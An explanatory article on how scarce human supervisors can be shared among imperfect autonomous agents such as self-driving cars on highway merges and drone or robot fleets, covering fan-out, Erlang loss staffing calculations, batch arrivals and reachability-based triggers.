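# Sharing limited human supervision among imperfect autonomous agents

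## Why not keep one person watching each machine?

Autonomous agents are machines and programs that act on their own for a stretch of time, such as driverless cars, warehouse robots, drones, and software that writes and runs code. They work well most of the time but sometimes fail. The usual safeguard is a supervisor, a person who can correct an agent, advise it or take over from it. Under continuous supervision, one person watches one agent all the time. A fleet of a thousand driverless cars then needs at least a thousand people on duty, which removes much of the reason for building the cars. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) asked whether we can avoid having one human supervise one machine at all times where safety is at stake.

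The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied cars that merge onto highways. In their scheme, a car drives itself, and a remote supervisor takes the controls only for merges that could end in a collision. They concluded that "clever allocation" of supervisors may ease the early use of imperfect agents where mistakes can kill. Their standard is the safety that a capable and attentive human driver achieves, which still allows for some crashes. The scheme relies on the supervisor to meet that standard, so a supervised merge is only as safe as the supervisor's driving.

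### Ways to spend a supervisor's time

Companies that hold California's basic permit for testing autonomous vehicles must keep a test driver in the car to supervise it continuously. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the rules the department adopted that April, describes the job as sitting in the driver's seat, monitoring the road, supervising the automated system and being able to take over immediately. Thirty-six companies held such permits in June 2026, and six had received one for testing without a driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

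On-call supervision replaces the constant watcher with someone who attends to an agent only when a rule, a schedule or the agent itself calls for it. The condition for calling the supervisor is the trigger, and each episode of advice, correction or takeover is an intervention. Approval in advance, where the agent stops before certain actions and waits for permission, needs no live watching. Review afterwards, where a person reads the record of what the agent did, doesn't either. Review takes little effort and is easy to schedule, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists asking, approving, observing, intervening and auditing as uses of human judgment that all need well-calibrated triggers, and recommends that researchers optimise where the judgment goes instead of minimising how often people act.

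Organisations built from many software agents can mix these arrangements. *Relic* (2026) suggests that they might settle routine, reversible matters internally, send people periodic summaries of recurring matters that can wait, and pass high-impact or irreversible decisions straight to a person. While a decision is pending, the agents can wait, slow down, carry on, or postpone any action they could not undo. A car halfway down an on-ramp can do almost none of these things. Task size also matters. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), twelve of them from one company, gave their software agents fairly small tasks, for which live monitoring was optional and later review was easier.

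For vehicles, there is a further distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or answers a question while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates. *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE International, 2021), an interview, describes separating the two as one of the hardest issues in the 2021 revision of the industry's standard vocabulary. It gives the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The car signals a person in the operations centre, who is driving remotely if they watch through the car's cameras and steer it round with a joystick, but assisting if they send instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. The choice changes the car's official classification,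 as Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) reported. The steered car counts as Level 3, where the system may rely on a human to take over, and the advised car as Level 4, where it must be able to reach a safe stop alone.

The British definition differs slightly. Under BSI (2023), from the national standards body, someone who only monitors the road from afar, ready for an immediate safety-critical intervention, counts as driving remotely. By either definition, the supervisors Hickert and colleagues imagine would be remote drivers operating at highway speed. *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles*, an MIT News article from the researchers' own university, describes such high-speed supervision as hypothetical and not in use.

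### Air traffic control and supervisory control

Hickert and colleagues borrowed remote supervision from air traffic control, where one controller on the ground coordinates many aircraft. The analogy is loose in two respects. Each airliner has pilots aboard, so the controller's work is closer to remote assistance than to remote driving. Aircraft also stay kilometres apart, while a highway merge, as Hickert and colleagues note, requires precision in metres and leaves less time to act.

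The other ancestor is the study of supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists the supervisor's functions as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. On-call supervision mainly reduces the monitoring. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gave a procedure for calculating how long a supervisor should wait between looks, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls at each look using the best information available. In an experiment from the same line of work, *Supervisory sampling and control*, people tried to predict a randomly wandering signal and incurred a penalty each time they looked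 at it. They departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways.

Those studies concerned one person and one process. A person supervising many agents cannot watch the others while checking one. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) writes that detailed supervision may be feasible for one software agent but is not for hundreds, so somebody must decide which agents deserve scrutiny and weigh the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of letting an agent act alone.

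### Five premises

Sharing one supervisor among many agents is safe only if five conditions all hold, and any one of them can fail on its own. Risk must be concentrated in short periods, and something must recognise those periods in advance. A person must do better than the agent during them and be able to take over quickly enough. Finally, agents must rarely need help at the same time.

Fatal accidents in commercial aviation are concentrated in a few short phases of flight. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2023) counts 32 fatal accidents worldwide from 2013 through 2022. Final approach and landing take about 4% of a 90-minute flight and had 46% of those accidents. Takeoff and initial climb take 2% of the time and had 21%, while cruise takes 57% and had 9%. Per minute, approach and landing had about seventy times as many fatal accidents as cruise. The ratio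 falls to roughly twelve for deaths on board, because accidents at altitude are few but kill more people per accident. Approach and landing had about a fifth of these deaths, and cruise had about a quarter. The best place for a supervisor therefore depends on which harm one is trying to prevent.

Crashes on city streets are somewhat concentrated too. The California State Assembly quotes figures showing that 12% of San Francisco's streets have more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes. But most of this data comes from human drivers, and an automated car may fail in places where people do well.

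Merges are easy to anticipate because maps show every on-ramp. Hickert and colleagues also list construction zones, school zones and known accident hotspots as predictable dangers, but they set unforeseen events outside their scope. The California State Assembly briefing describes one such event from 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Its automated driving system had shut itself down over a tiny rounding discrepancy, and the car struck the sign within 2.5 seconds. A map could not have predicted where this would happen, and an on-call supervisor could not have stepped in soon enough, because the merging analysis allows five to eight seconds for a person to take control safely.

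A person who takes over remotely may not do better than the machine. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal crash per hundred million miles, according to MIT News, but those drivers sit in the car. A remote supervisor sees through cameras, over a network link, after a sudden change of scene. Hickert and colleagues chose merging partly because drivers sometimes settle it with implicit signals or a wave of the hand, and the other driver can't see a remote supervisor wave. But people who watch a reliable machine for hours lose alertness, so continuous supervision has less of an advantage than it seems to.

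A fast handover matters much less where the agent can stop and wait. Under guidance from AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, a car that meets conditions it wasn't designed for brings itself to a "minimal risk condition", usually a stable stop, and can request remote assistance. Stopping gives the supervisor time, but it holds up whoever is behind the car, and on an on-ramp the stopped car may itself be a hazard.

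Calls for help that arrive independently seldom pile up, but some causes affect a whole fleet at once, and a staff that seems ample on an average day can then be far too small. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, and one city dispatcher who phoned the company waited on hold for 53 minutes.

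### What a well-placed minute is worth

If the premises hold, the rule for allocating attention is short: spend the next minute where it averts the most expected harm. For each agent,

benefit of attending = expected harm if left alone − expected harm with a supervisor

and the supervisor goes to the agent with the largest benefit. That need not be the agent in the greatest danger. Suppose one car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing in the next minute and a supervisor would prevent a tenth of such crashes. Another has a 1 in 2,000 chance and a supervisor would prevent four fifths. Attending to the first car averts 1 crash in 10,000 such minutes; attending to the second averts 4. The second car should get the help.

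A rule this simple is exactly right in at least one setting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that put questions to a single shared person. If only that person can supply the answers, each answer takes the same time and the agents have no other work to do, then answering the most important question first is optimal. This is an instance of a scheduling rule from 1956. The result doesn't determine the best order when agents can find some answers themselves. A minute-by-minute rule also ignores later events, such as a second car needing the same supervisor before the first has finished.

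An invented example shows how much depends on the trigger. Suppose that 2% of an agent's operating time holds 80% of its risk. If a supervisor attends for exactly that 2% and prevents every accident in it, 20% of the risk remains. If the same supervisor attends for a random 2% of the time, 98% remains. In general,

risk remaining = 1 − (share of risk in the dangerous spells × share of those spells that the trigger catches × share of harm that the supervisor prevents)

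assuming that the spells are equally risky and that someone is free to answer every call.

| Invented arrangement | Supervisor's time per agent | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Help at random moments, always successful | 2% | 98% |
| Trigger catches every dangerous spell, help always successful | 2% | 20% |
| Trigger catches half the dangerous spells, help always successful | 1% | 60% |
| Trigger catches half, help prevents three quarters of the harm | 1% | 70% |
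| Continuous supervision that prevents four fifths of all harm | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, a continuous watcher who misses a fifth of the harm leaves as much risk as a perfect on-call supervisor, and takes fifty times as much attention. But a trigger that misses half the dangerous spells triples the remaining risk, and the supervisor's skill can't make up for that. False alarms increase the number of supervisors needed rather than the risk. If the trigger also fires during a harmless 4% of the time, each agent takes up 6% of a supervisor's time instead of 2%, and one person can serve at most about 17 agents instead of 50.

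### Eighteen cars per supervisor

Hickert and colleagues make a rough estimate of how many cars one person could supervise on American highways. They assume a trip of 15 miles at 50 miles an hour, which takes 18 minutes and includes one merge. They also assume that a supervisor needs 60 seconds to take control and complete the merge safely. Each car therefore needs a person for one minute in eighteen, or about 5.6% of the trip, so one person could cover 18 cars. In this estimate the supervisor handles every merge, with no attempt to pick out the dangerous ones.

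Only about a third of the miles that Americans drive are on interstates and similar roads, so across all driving one person could supervise about 54 cars. The paper gives "up to 52" in one place and a range of 18 to 66 in another, and neither upper figure follows exactly from the stated inputs. MIT News puts the highway share at about half of all miles, which would lower the number to 36. The number could also be higher, because a supervisor's workload depends on the share of time that cars spend on highways, and cars cover highway miles faster. If traffic elsewhere averaged 25 miles an hour, highway driving would take up only a fifth of the time, and one person could cover 90 cars. Because the result varies this much with the inputs, the estimate is reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

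It is also an upper limit, because it assumes that merges reach the supervisor one after another "without gaps or delays". In practice merges can overlap, so a safe staffing level has to leave people idle some of the time to keep someone free for when that happens.

The saving still looks large when simulated traffic replaces the round numbers. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) reconstructed one weekday's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties and found that remote supervision needed over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. However, the remote supervisors would cover only the merges, while a person in the car covers the whole trip, so the cars would already have to be safe without supervision between merges.

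## How many machines can one supervisor cover?

The estimate of 18 highway cars per supervisor is an example of fan-out, the term human-robot interaction researchers use for the number of agents one supervisor can handle at once. Fan-out describes one person with a fixed set of agents. A company with many supervisors needs a different calculation, which engineers developed a century ago for telephone exchanges, because any supervisor who is free can take the next call.

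### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a robot that has just received instructions and is then left alone. Its performance tends to decline as time passes. Neglect time is how long it can go before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to set it right. From these,

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

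A robot that works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help has a fan-out of 10. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other nine work alone. The highway estimate uses the same calculation, with 17 minutes alone and 1 minute of help for each car.

Ten such robots would occupy the supervisor for the whole shift. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the same supervisor could supervise seven robots.

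Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept making progress. The results were much too high because real users didn't wait for a robot to fail. They redirected it when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood then timed how long a robot stayed active after each command, which matched users' behaviour better.

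Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood split it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to review, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ more. A fan-out calculated from a trial with two robots will therefore be too high for a team of ten.

Another difficulty arises when safety is at stake, because neglect time comes from a curve of average performance, and a car that drives very well on average can still fail suddenly. For such an agent, the useful neglect time is the time until the next danger, which somebody has to predict.

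### Waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that help begins as soon as a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a robot spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 1 minute for attention, fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5. A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

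The formula counts both kinds of waiting as time taken from the supervisor. This is reasonable for unnoticed problems, when the supervisor is doing nothing useful, but it overstates the time lost to queues, when the supervisor is helping another robot. If all the waiting came from queues, each robot would need 1 minute of the supervisor's work in every 11, and one person could in principle serve 11 robots, though each robot would spend a minute of every cycle below standard. The formula therefore isn't strictly an upper limit in this case, although Cummings and Mitchell present it as one, and not as a forecast.

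Cummings and Mitchell's experiment suggests that unnoticed problems matter more than queues. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time. Waiting time due to unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queuing. With the measured waits included in the formula, predicted capacity in the busier sessions fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning display.

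Only three people were assigned to each of the four displays, so the comparison between them is weak. One display highlighted coming periods of heavy work and recommended ways to relieve them. The people who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones and weren't effectively controlling even four. The 36% fall came from the most automated display, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds. Reducing the number of tasks with software doesn't ensure that the supervisor notices the ones that remain.

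### What happens when people get more robots

A direct way to find fan-out is to add robots until the results stop improving. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that this plateau occurs at about eight simulated robots in Olsen and Wood's search task, and that some tasks have no plateau.

More robots can also make the result worse. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, had 16 people direct teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch 22 objects from a building with an unknown layout. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out. Teams of four to six robots scored highest. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots left inside kept rising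 with team size.

People didn't have to use all eight robots and could have scored about as well with six, but only three people left two outside. The others tended to send in too many and then spent the last minute trying to get them out. Supervisors may therefore not recognise when they have too many agents, so a fleet operator should have somebody else set the limit.

The most recent drone experiment used larger fleets and more experienced people. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six expert pilots a mixed-reality headset that showed drones inspecting buildings in a miniature city. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, in varying order, for seven minutes at a time. The drones flew themselves but sometimes lost their satellite position or came too close to something, and larger fleets had proportionally more position errors. Three times in each session,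 the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilot what was going on.

| Fleet size | Inspection points covered per drone | Total covered, out of 532 | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 | 0.86 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 | 0.61 | 6.3 |

The totals are the average per drone multiplied by fleet size. The second five drones added 184 points, and the third five added about 100. The supervisor may have been reaching a limit. But the 15-drone fleets covered about 90% of all the points, assuming that none counted twice, so some drones may instead have run out of work. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation, and it makes fan-out look lower than it is.

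Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining awareness, but the study's scores suggest a lower number if safety is the concern. Nearly all of the drop in awareness of drone status came between 5 and 10 drones, while output per drone hardly changed, so a company that measured only output would have seen no reason to stop at five. The study is small, and some of its questions, such as how many drones had stopped, get harder with more drones. But the pilots' comments are consistent with the scores. One professional said of the largest fleet, "15 I only do in a simulator", and most thought five was realistic for actual flights.

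### One person and a hundred robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report a much larger number than these results. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, they conclude that one person can. They studied a field exercise in November 2021, at an American army site built for urban training, where a mixed swarm of small drones and ground robots searched buildings and dealt with mock enemies. Two trained commanders took turns supervising the swarm. On the main days of data collection, a commander had about 80 to 90 physical robots, plus between 30 and 125 simulated ones. The commander's workload, estimated from sensors on the body and in the room, reached the overload level in 3.2% of 12,181 readings.

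The number is large because the commanders gave orders to groups. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, a commander selects a play, as a quarterback does, and makes small adjustments. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) connects this to fan-out by explaining that one command sent to many robots divides the interaction time among them. If each minute of help in the earlier example served a group of ten robots, one supervisor could handle ten groups, or 100 robots.

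This works only when the robots in a group need the same instruction. Two cars on different on-ramps each need their own minute of the supervisor's time, because each has a different gap in traffic to judge. The exercise could also tolerate failures that would be unacceptable on a road. Mock enemies disabled many of the robots as part of the game, and other team members stood by as safety spotters and changed batteries.

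The workload figure also deserves some caution because its visual component wasn't measured. The commanders wore virtual-reality headsets and did most of their work by looking, but the headsets left no room for an eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead used an average from an existing model, which would not have captured a moment of visual overload. Both commanders worked together to direct the largest swarm, which had 140 physical and 60 simulated robots, and the researchers recorded no data from that session. The exercise shows that one person can direct a hundred robots on a mission, but not that one person could rescue any of them within seconds.

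### Offered load

The number of supervisors needed depends on the offered load, which is the average number who would be busy if every call were served. It equals the arrival rate (calls per hour) multiplied by the service time (how long a supervisor spends on each call, including the time to understand the situation). If 600 calls arrive each hour and each takes one minute, they create ten hours of work per hour, so the offered load is 10.

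Fan-out is the number of agents whose combined load is 1, which fully occupies one person. A robot that needs 1 minute of help in every 10 contributes a load of 0.1, so the fan-out for such robots is ten.

A supervisor who is free most of the time can still receive overlapping calls for help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot arm needed while it learned various tasks, and estimated that ten such robots would keep one person busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. The highest figure was for a task with a test tube. The paper adds that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once. If alerts came at random, roughly a quarter to a third of those in the test-tube task would arrive while the person was already busy. The resulting wait hardly matters for a robot arm that can pause.

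The answer therefore depends on what happens to a call when nobody is free. Some calls can wait, such as one from a robotaxi that has stopped behind a parked van. Others are lost if nobody answers at once. A car that is about to merge will go ahead without supervision, and a supervisor who becomes free ten seconds later will be too late to help.

Considerably more supervisors are needed when calls can't wait. Suppose the offered load is 10, and calls arrive at random and last about one minute. If calls can wait, 12 supervisors are enough for many purposes. About 45% of calls wait, and the average wait over all calls is about 13 seconds. If calls can't wait, the same 12 supervisors miss 12% of them.

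### The Erlang formula

Hickert and colleagues treat merges as calls that can't wait. Their Theorem 1 gives the fraction that go unserved, using a result known as the Erlang loss formula after the Danish engineer who derived it for telephone lines. With k supervisors and an offered load of a,

fraction unserved = (a^k ÷ k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²÷2! + a³÷3! + … + a^k÷k!)

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. In the paper, a appears as λ/μ. The arrival rate λ counts calls from all the on-ramps together, and μ is the number of calls that one supervisor could finish in an hour. How a merging car comes to make a call is a matter of geometry and speed, which the formula takes as given.

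Each term in the bottom line is the weight for a certain number of busy supervisors, from none to all k. The weights follow from the fact that, over a long period, the team goes from one busy supervisor to two as often as it goes back. New calls push the number up at a steady rate, while two busy supervisors finish calls twice as fast as one. The share of time with two busy is therefore a/2 times the share with one busy, the share with three busy is a/3 times the share with two, and so on. The top line is the weight for all k being busy, and dividing it by the sum of the weights gives the share of time when everyone is busy. Because calls come in at random moments, the same share of calls arrive when everyone is busy.

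One supervisor with 18 highway cars has a load of 1, which means the cars need exactly as much attention as the person can give. The weights are 1 and 1, so the supervisor misses half of all merges and is idle half the time. With two supervisors for the same load, the weights are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the fraction of calls unserved is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20%.

### Why pooling helps

Suppose ten on-ramps each produce a load of 1, and the operator wants fewer than 0.1% of calls to go unserved. If each ramp has its own team, each team needs 6 people, because 5 would miss 0.3% of calls, so the ten teams need 60 people. A single pool serving all ten ramps has a load of 10 and needs only 21 people.

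| Offered load | Supervisors needed | Calls unserved | Time each supervisor is busy | Highway cars per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.05% | 17% | 3 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.09% | 48% | 9 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.10% | 78% | 14 |

The last column uses the earlier figures of an 18-minute trip with a single one-minute merge. Its values approach the ideal of 18 cars per supervisor only in very large pools.

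Pooling helps because busy moments at different ramps seldom coincide. When calls are independent, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of the load. That variation is 100% of the average for a load of 1, about 32% for a load of 10, and 10% for a load of 100. Small teams therefore need much more spare capacity relative to their work than large ones do. The benefit depends on every supervisor being able to take a call from any ramp, which may mean learning the roads of several cities.

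At the largest size, people's endurance limits coverage before chance does. Each supervisor in the bottom row is busy 78% of the time, and studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that performance falls above 70%. Keeping to 70% would take 143 supervisors instead of 128, with each covering about 13 cars.

Coverage is the share of calls that a supervisor can take immediately, and in this model raising it to very high levels takes surprisingly few extra people. Hickert and colleagues aim for coverage of up to 99.9999%. For a load of 10, going from one unserved call in a thousand to one in a million takes 29 people instead of 21. Such figures deserve scepticism because they describe only how often independent calls happen to coincide. At one in a million, almost any event that triggers many calls together, such as a software fault or a burst of rain, would be more likely to cause a shortage.

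Team size also has to be based on the peak load rather than the daily average. A team of 21 would miss almost 5% of calls during a rush hour with a load of 16, even if the average over the day were 10. A small percentage of missed calls can still be a large number. If a pool receives 1,200 calls an hour and misses 0.09% of them, about one car an hour has to merge without supervision. Most of those merges would end safely, since the trigger is deliberately cautious, so estimating the number of crashes requires knowing how often an unsupervised merge goes wrong.

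### Two details of the theorem

Theorem 1 requires calls to arrive more slowly than one supervisor can finish them. Hickert and colleagues say this is needed for a valid steady state, but the formula holds for any load. Their model drops calls that arrive when every supervisor is busy, so the number in progress can never exceed the number of supervisors. The condition would be needed if calls queued for a single supervisor, because the queue would otherwise grow forever.

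The paper's traffic figures violate the condition. In one of its main examples, 10,000 vehicles an hour enter the highway, supervising a merge takes 30 seconds on average, and highway traffic makes supervision necessary 40% of the time. If 30% of the vehicles drive themselves, they produce 1,200 calls an hour. One supervisor can finish 120, so the offered load is 10, the same as in the pooling example. The stated condition would restrict the theorem to loads below 1, which for this traffic means a share of self-driving cars below 3%. One of the paper's charts shows a team of 45 supervisors, far more than such a small load would need. Dropping the condition changes none of the results.

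Hickert and colleagues also worry about their assumption that service times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short times are the most common. They point out that supervising a merge is rarely almost instantaneous, and suggest using simulation to model more realistic durations. Simulation isn't needed to calculate the fraction of calls unserved, because the Erlang loss formula depends on the average service time but not on how the times are distributed around it.

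This is easy to see with one supervisor, who alternates between calls and free periods that last until the next random call. The share of time spent busy depends only on the average length of each. Queuing theorists have proved the same for any number of supervisors, provided that calls arrive at random and unserved calls don't come back. A car that slowed down on the ramp and called again would break the second condition.

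The spread of service times does matter when calls can wait. Suppose one supervisor is busy half the time with calls that average one minute. The average wait is 30 seconds if every call takes exactly a minute, but it rises to a minute if the durations are exponentially distributed, because other calls queue behind the occasional long one.

### Calls that come in batches

A real fleet is most likely to violate the assumptions of randomness and independence. Traffic lights release cars in groups, and a stalled lorry can stop several robotaxis on the same street. Hickert and colleagues mention earlier work by Hampshire and colleagues on driverless fleets, in which calls arrive in batches and people give the vehicles input without driving them. But the merging analysis assumes single, independent arrivals.

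In the pooling example, the benefit of pooling disappears if the offered load stays at 10 but calls arrive ten at a time, all beginning and ending together. Each batch then acts like one large call that needs ten supervisors, and the load measured in batches is 1. The team of 21, which missed 0.09% of single calls, can serve only two batches at once and misses nearly a fifth of all calls. A team of 60 misses 0.05%, the same share as ten separate teams of six.

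Daw, Hampshire and Pender analyse the general case in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019). They let the batches and the number of staff grow in proportion, and prove that the queue, measured relative to batch size, approaches a pattern that still jumps whenever a batch arrives. Growth smooths out the fluctuations when arrivals are single, but not when batches grow along with the fleet, so twice the fleet then needs about twice the spare staff. The number of spare staff a larger fleet needs therefore depends largely on whether it has more incidents or bigger ones. Expanding into a new city mostly adds separate incidents, whereas putting more cars on the same streets, or the same software in every car, makes each incident bigger. A surge is the extreme case, a single batch that may include most of the fleet.

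### Supervisors who slow down

How quickly people work depends on how busy they are, but so far we have used the same service time at every workload. Savla and Frazzoli studied a queue in which the time per task depends on how busy the person has recently been. They drew on psychological findings that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal and worse when they have too little or too much to do.

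Small changes in supervisors' speed have large effects on a pool. If each call takes 20% longer, an offered load of 10 becomes 12. The team of 21 then misses 0.56% of calls that can't wait, six times as many as before. For calls that can wait, the 12 supervisors who kept the average wait to 13 seconds now receive work as fast as they can do it, and the queue grows without limit. If the longer queue slows them further, the pool cannot recover until the number of calls drops.

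*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that recent workload affects operators, though its drone experiments did not measure whether supervisors would slow down by 20%. 34 people watched a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones, between 4 and 24 at a time. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to report more effort than when the number had stayed the same. After a jump of eight drones or more, they were less accurate. The effects of small changes were modest, and watching for a missing dot is very different from taking control of a car. But the loss of accuracy after a sudden jump is a concern for on-call supervision, where a quiet spell can end in several calls at once.

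Savla and Frazzoli's remedy is to hold tasks back until the supervisor's recent workload has fallen below a threshold. They proved that, when identical tasks arrive at regular intervals, a suitable threshold lets a person sustain the highest possible rate of work. An operator could use such a rule for robotaxis that have stopped somewhere safe, but not for a car on an on-ramp, which can't wait for the supervisor's workload to fall.

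## When must a person step in, and can machines make that rarer?

So far we have taken the number of calls as given. In the merging scheme, it depends on a trigger based on speeds and distances. A more cautious trigger calls people to more merges that would have gone well anyway. The number of calls also depends on whether cars already on the highway make room for the merging car.

### Could both cars get there?

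Hickert and colleagues base their trigger on reachability, meaning where a vehicle could get to within a given time. They set that time, the horizon, at the 5 to 8 seconds a person needs to take control safely. The system checks whether the merging car and at least one highway car could both reach the merge point within the horizon. If so, a supervisor takes control until the merge is complete. If not, the cars can't collide at the merge point within the horizon, so the merging car continues alone while the system keeps checking.

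The farthest a car can travel within the horizon is

distance = speed × time + ½ × maximum acceleration × time²

A highway car travelling at 25 metres per second (about 56 miles an hour), with a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, could cover 150 + 18 = 168 metres in 6 seconds. A merging car travelling at 15 metres per second could cover 108 metres in the same time. The system therefore calls a supervisor if the merging car is within 108 metres of the merge point while any highway car is within 168 metres of it.

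The rule is cautious because it assumes that both cars accelerate as hard as they can, ignores the speed limit, and does not account for whether they would arrive at the same time. A highway car 25 metres short of the merge point will be past it in a second, while a merging car 100 metres away needs more than five seconds to get there. Both are within reach of the merge point, so the system calls a supervisor even though the cars would not conflict.

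Some of this caution gives the supervisor extra time. If the merging car stays at 15 metres per second, it takes 7.2 seconds to cover its 108 metres instead of 6. But the rule isn't cautious enough if it assumes too little acceleration. A highway car that can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared could cover 204 metres in 6 seconds, and a system that assumed 1 metre per second squared would overlook that car if it were between 168 and 204 metres away.

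The evidence for the 5-second end of the range is weaker than it looks. In *Timing of Unstructured Transitions of Control in Automated Driving*, Mok, Johns and colleagues had a simulated car's automation fail without warning 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a road hazard. Most drivers with 5 or 8 seconds got past it safely, but few with 2 seconds did. Hickert and colleagues chose 5 seconds for their 2024 simulation, citing a review of 129 studies in which over 80% of 520 average takeover times were shorter than that. But an average below 5 seconds can still include many drivers who take longer. Hickert and colleagues also cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, in which 26 people took over a simulated car at 70 miles an hour. Those takeovers lasted from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal (2017). The drivers had no reason to hurry because there was no emergency, but unlike a remote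 supervisor they were already sitting in the car.

A longer horizon would accommodate slower supervisors but lead to more calls. Extending it from 5 seconds to 8 increases the highway car's reach from about 138 metres to 232.

### What false alarms cost

In busy traffic, most merges set off the trigger. If 1,000 cars an hour use the lane at 25 metres per second, they are 90 metres apart on average, so on average nearly two are within 168 metres of the merge point. If their positions are random, at least one is within that distance 85% of the time. Hickert and colleagues use 40% for this probability in their main examples, which under the same assumptions means fewer than 300 cars an hour.

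Hickert and colleagues later simulated Californian traffic with a 5-second horizon, comparing the trigger with supervising every merge. For cars that don't communicate with each other, the trigger reduced the average number of busy supervisors by about 60% in San Bernardino County, where traffic has the most space, by 40% in Orange County, and by only 19% in Los Angeles County.

False alarms can also make the roads less safe. Suppose that one unsupervised merge in 100,000 would end in a crash, and that the trigger calls a supervisor for half of all merges, including every dangerous one. Supervisors then handle 50,000 merges for each crash they could prevent. If taking over remotely causes a crash more than once in 50,000 times, perhaps because the video lags or the handover is clumsy, the scheme causes more crashes than it prevents. As the cars get better at merging, a cautious trigger is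 less likely to prevent more crashes than it causes.

Hickert and colleagues suggest replacing the reachability rule with a model that predicts danger from data. *FleetAgent* (2026) similarly uses short messages from a fleet's vehicles to identify which ones are likely to need an operator. A predictive trigger can ignore the highway car that will be gone in a second, but it no longer guarantees that every possible conflict leads to a call.

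### Cars that share their plans and cars that make room

The other way to reduce calls is to change the traffic. Hickert and colleagues compare three kinds of autonomous car that differ in what they do on the highway when another car wants to merge.

An unconnected car sends the others no information, so its whole 168-metre reach counts, just as it does for a human-driven car. A connected car that doesn't cooperate transmits its planned path, so the stretch of road that counts shrinks to roughly the car's own length. A cooperating car is also connected, and it adjusts its driving to keep the merge point clear, slowing down or stopping if necessary. This also holds back the human drivers behind it.

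A connected car might have to abandon its plan if a human driver ahead brakes suddenly, but the researchers argue that this rarely matters. A driver who brakes just before the merge point has already caused a call for human supervision, and one who brakes just after it leaves the connected car the whole horizon to respond.

To estimate the effect of cooperation, they treat the highway as a single-lane loop with cars scattered at random. Let the loop have length 1, so that the reach d is a fraction of it. Consider one human-driven car at a distance h before the merge point. It causes a call only if h is less than d and no cooperating car is in between. Each cooperating car has a probability of 1 − h of being elsewhere on the loop, so the probability that all S of them are elsewhere is (1 − h)^S. Adding this up over every distance from 0 to d gives

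probability that one human-driven car causes a call = (1 − (1 − d)^(S+1)) ÷ (S + 1)

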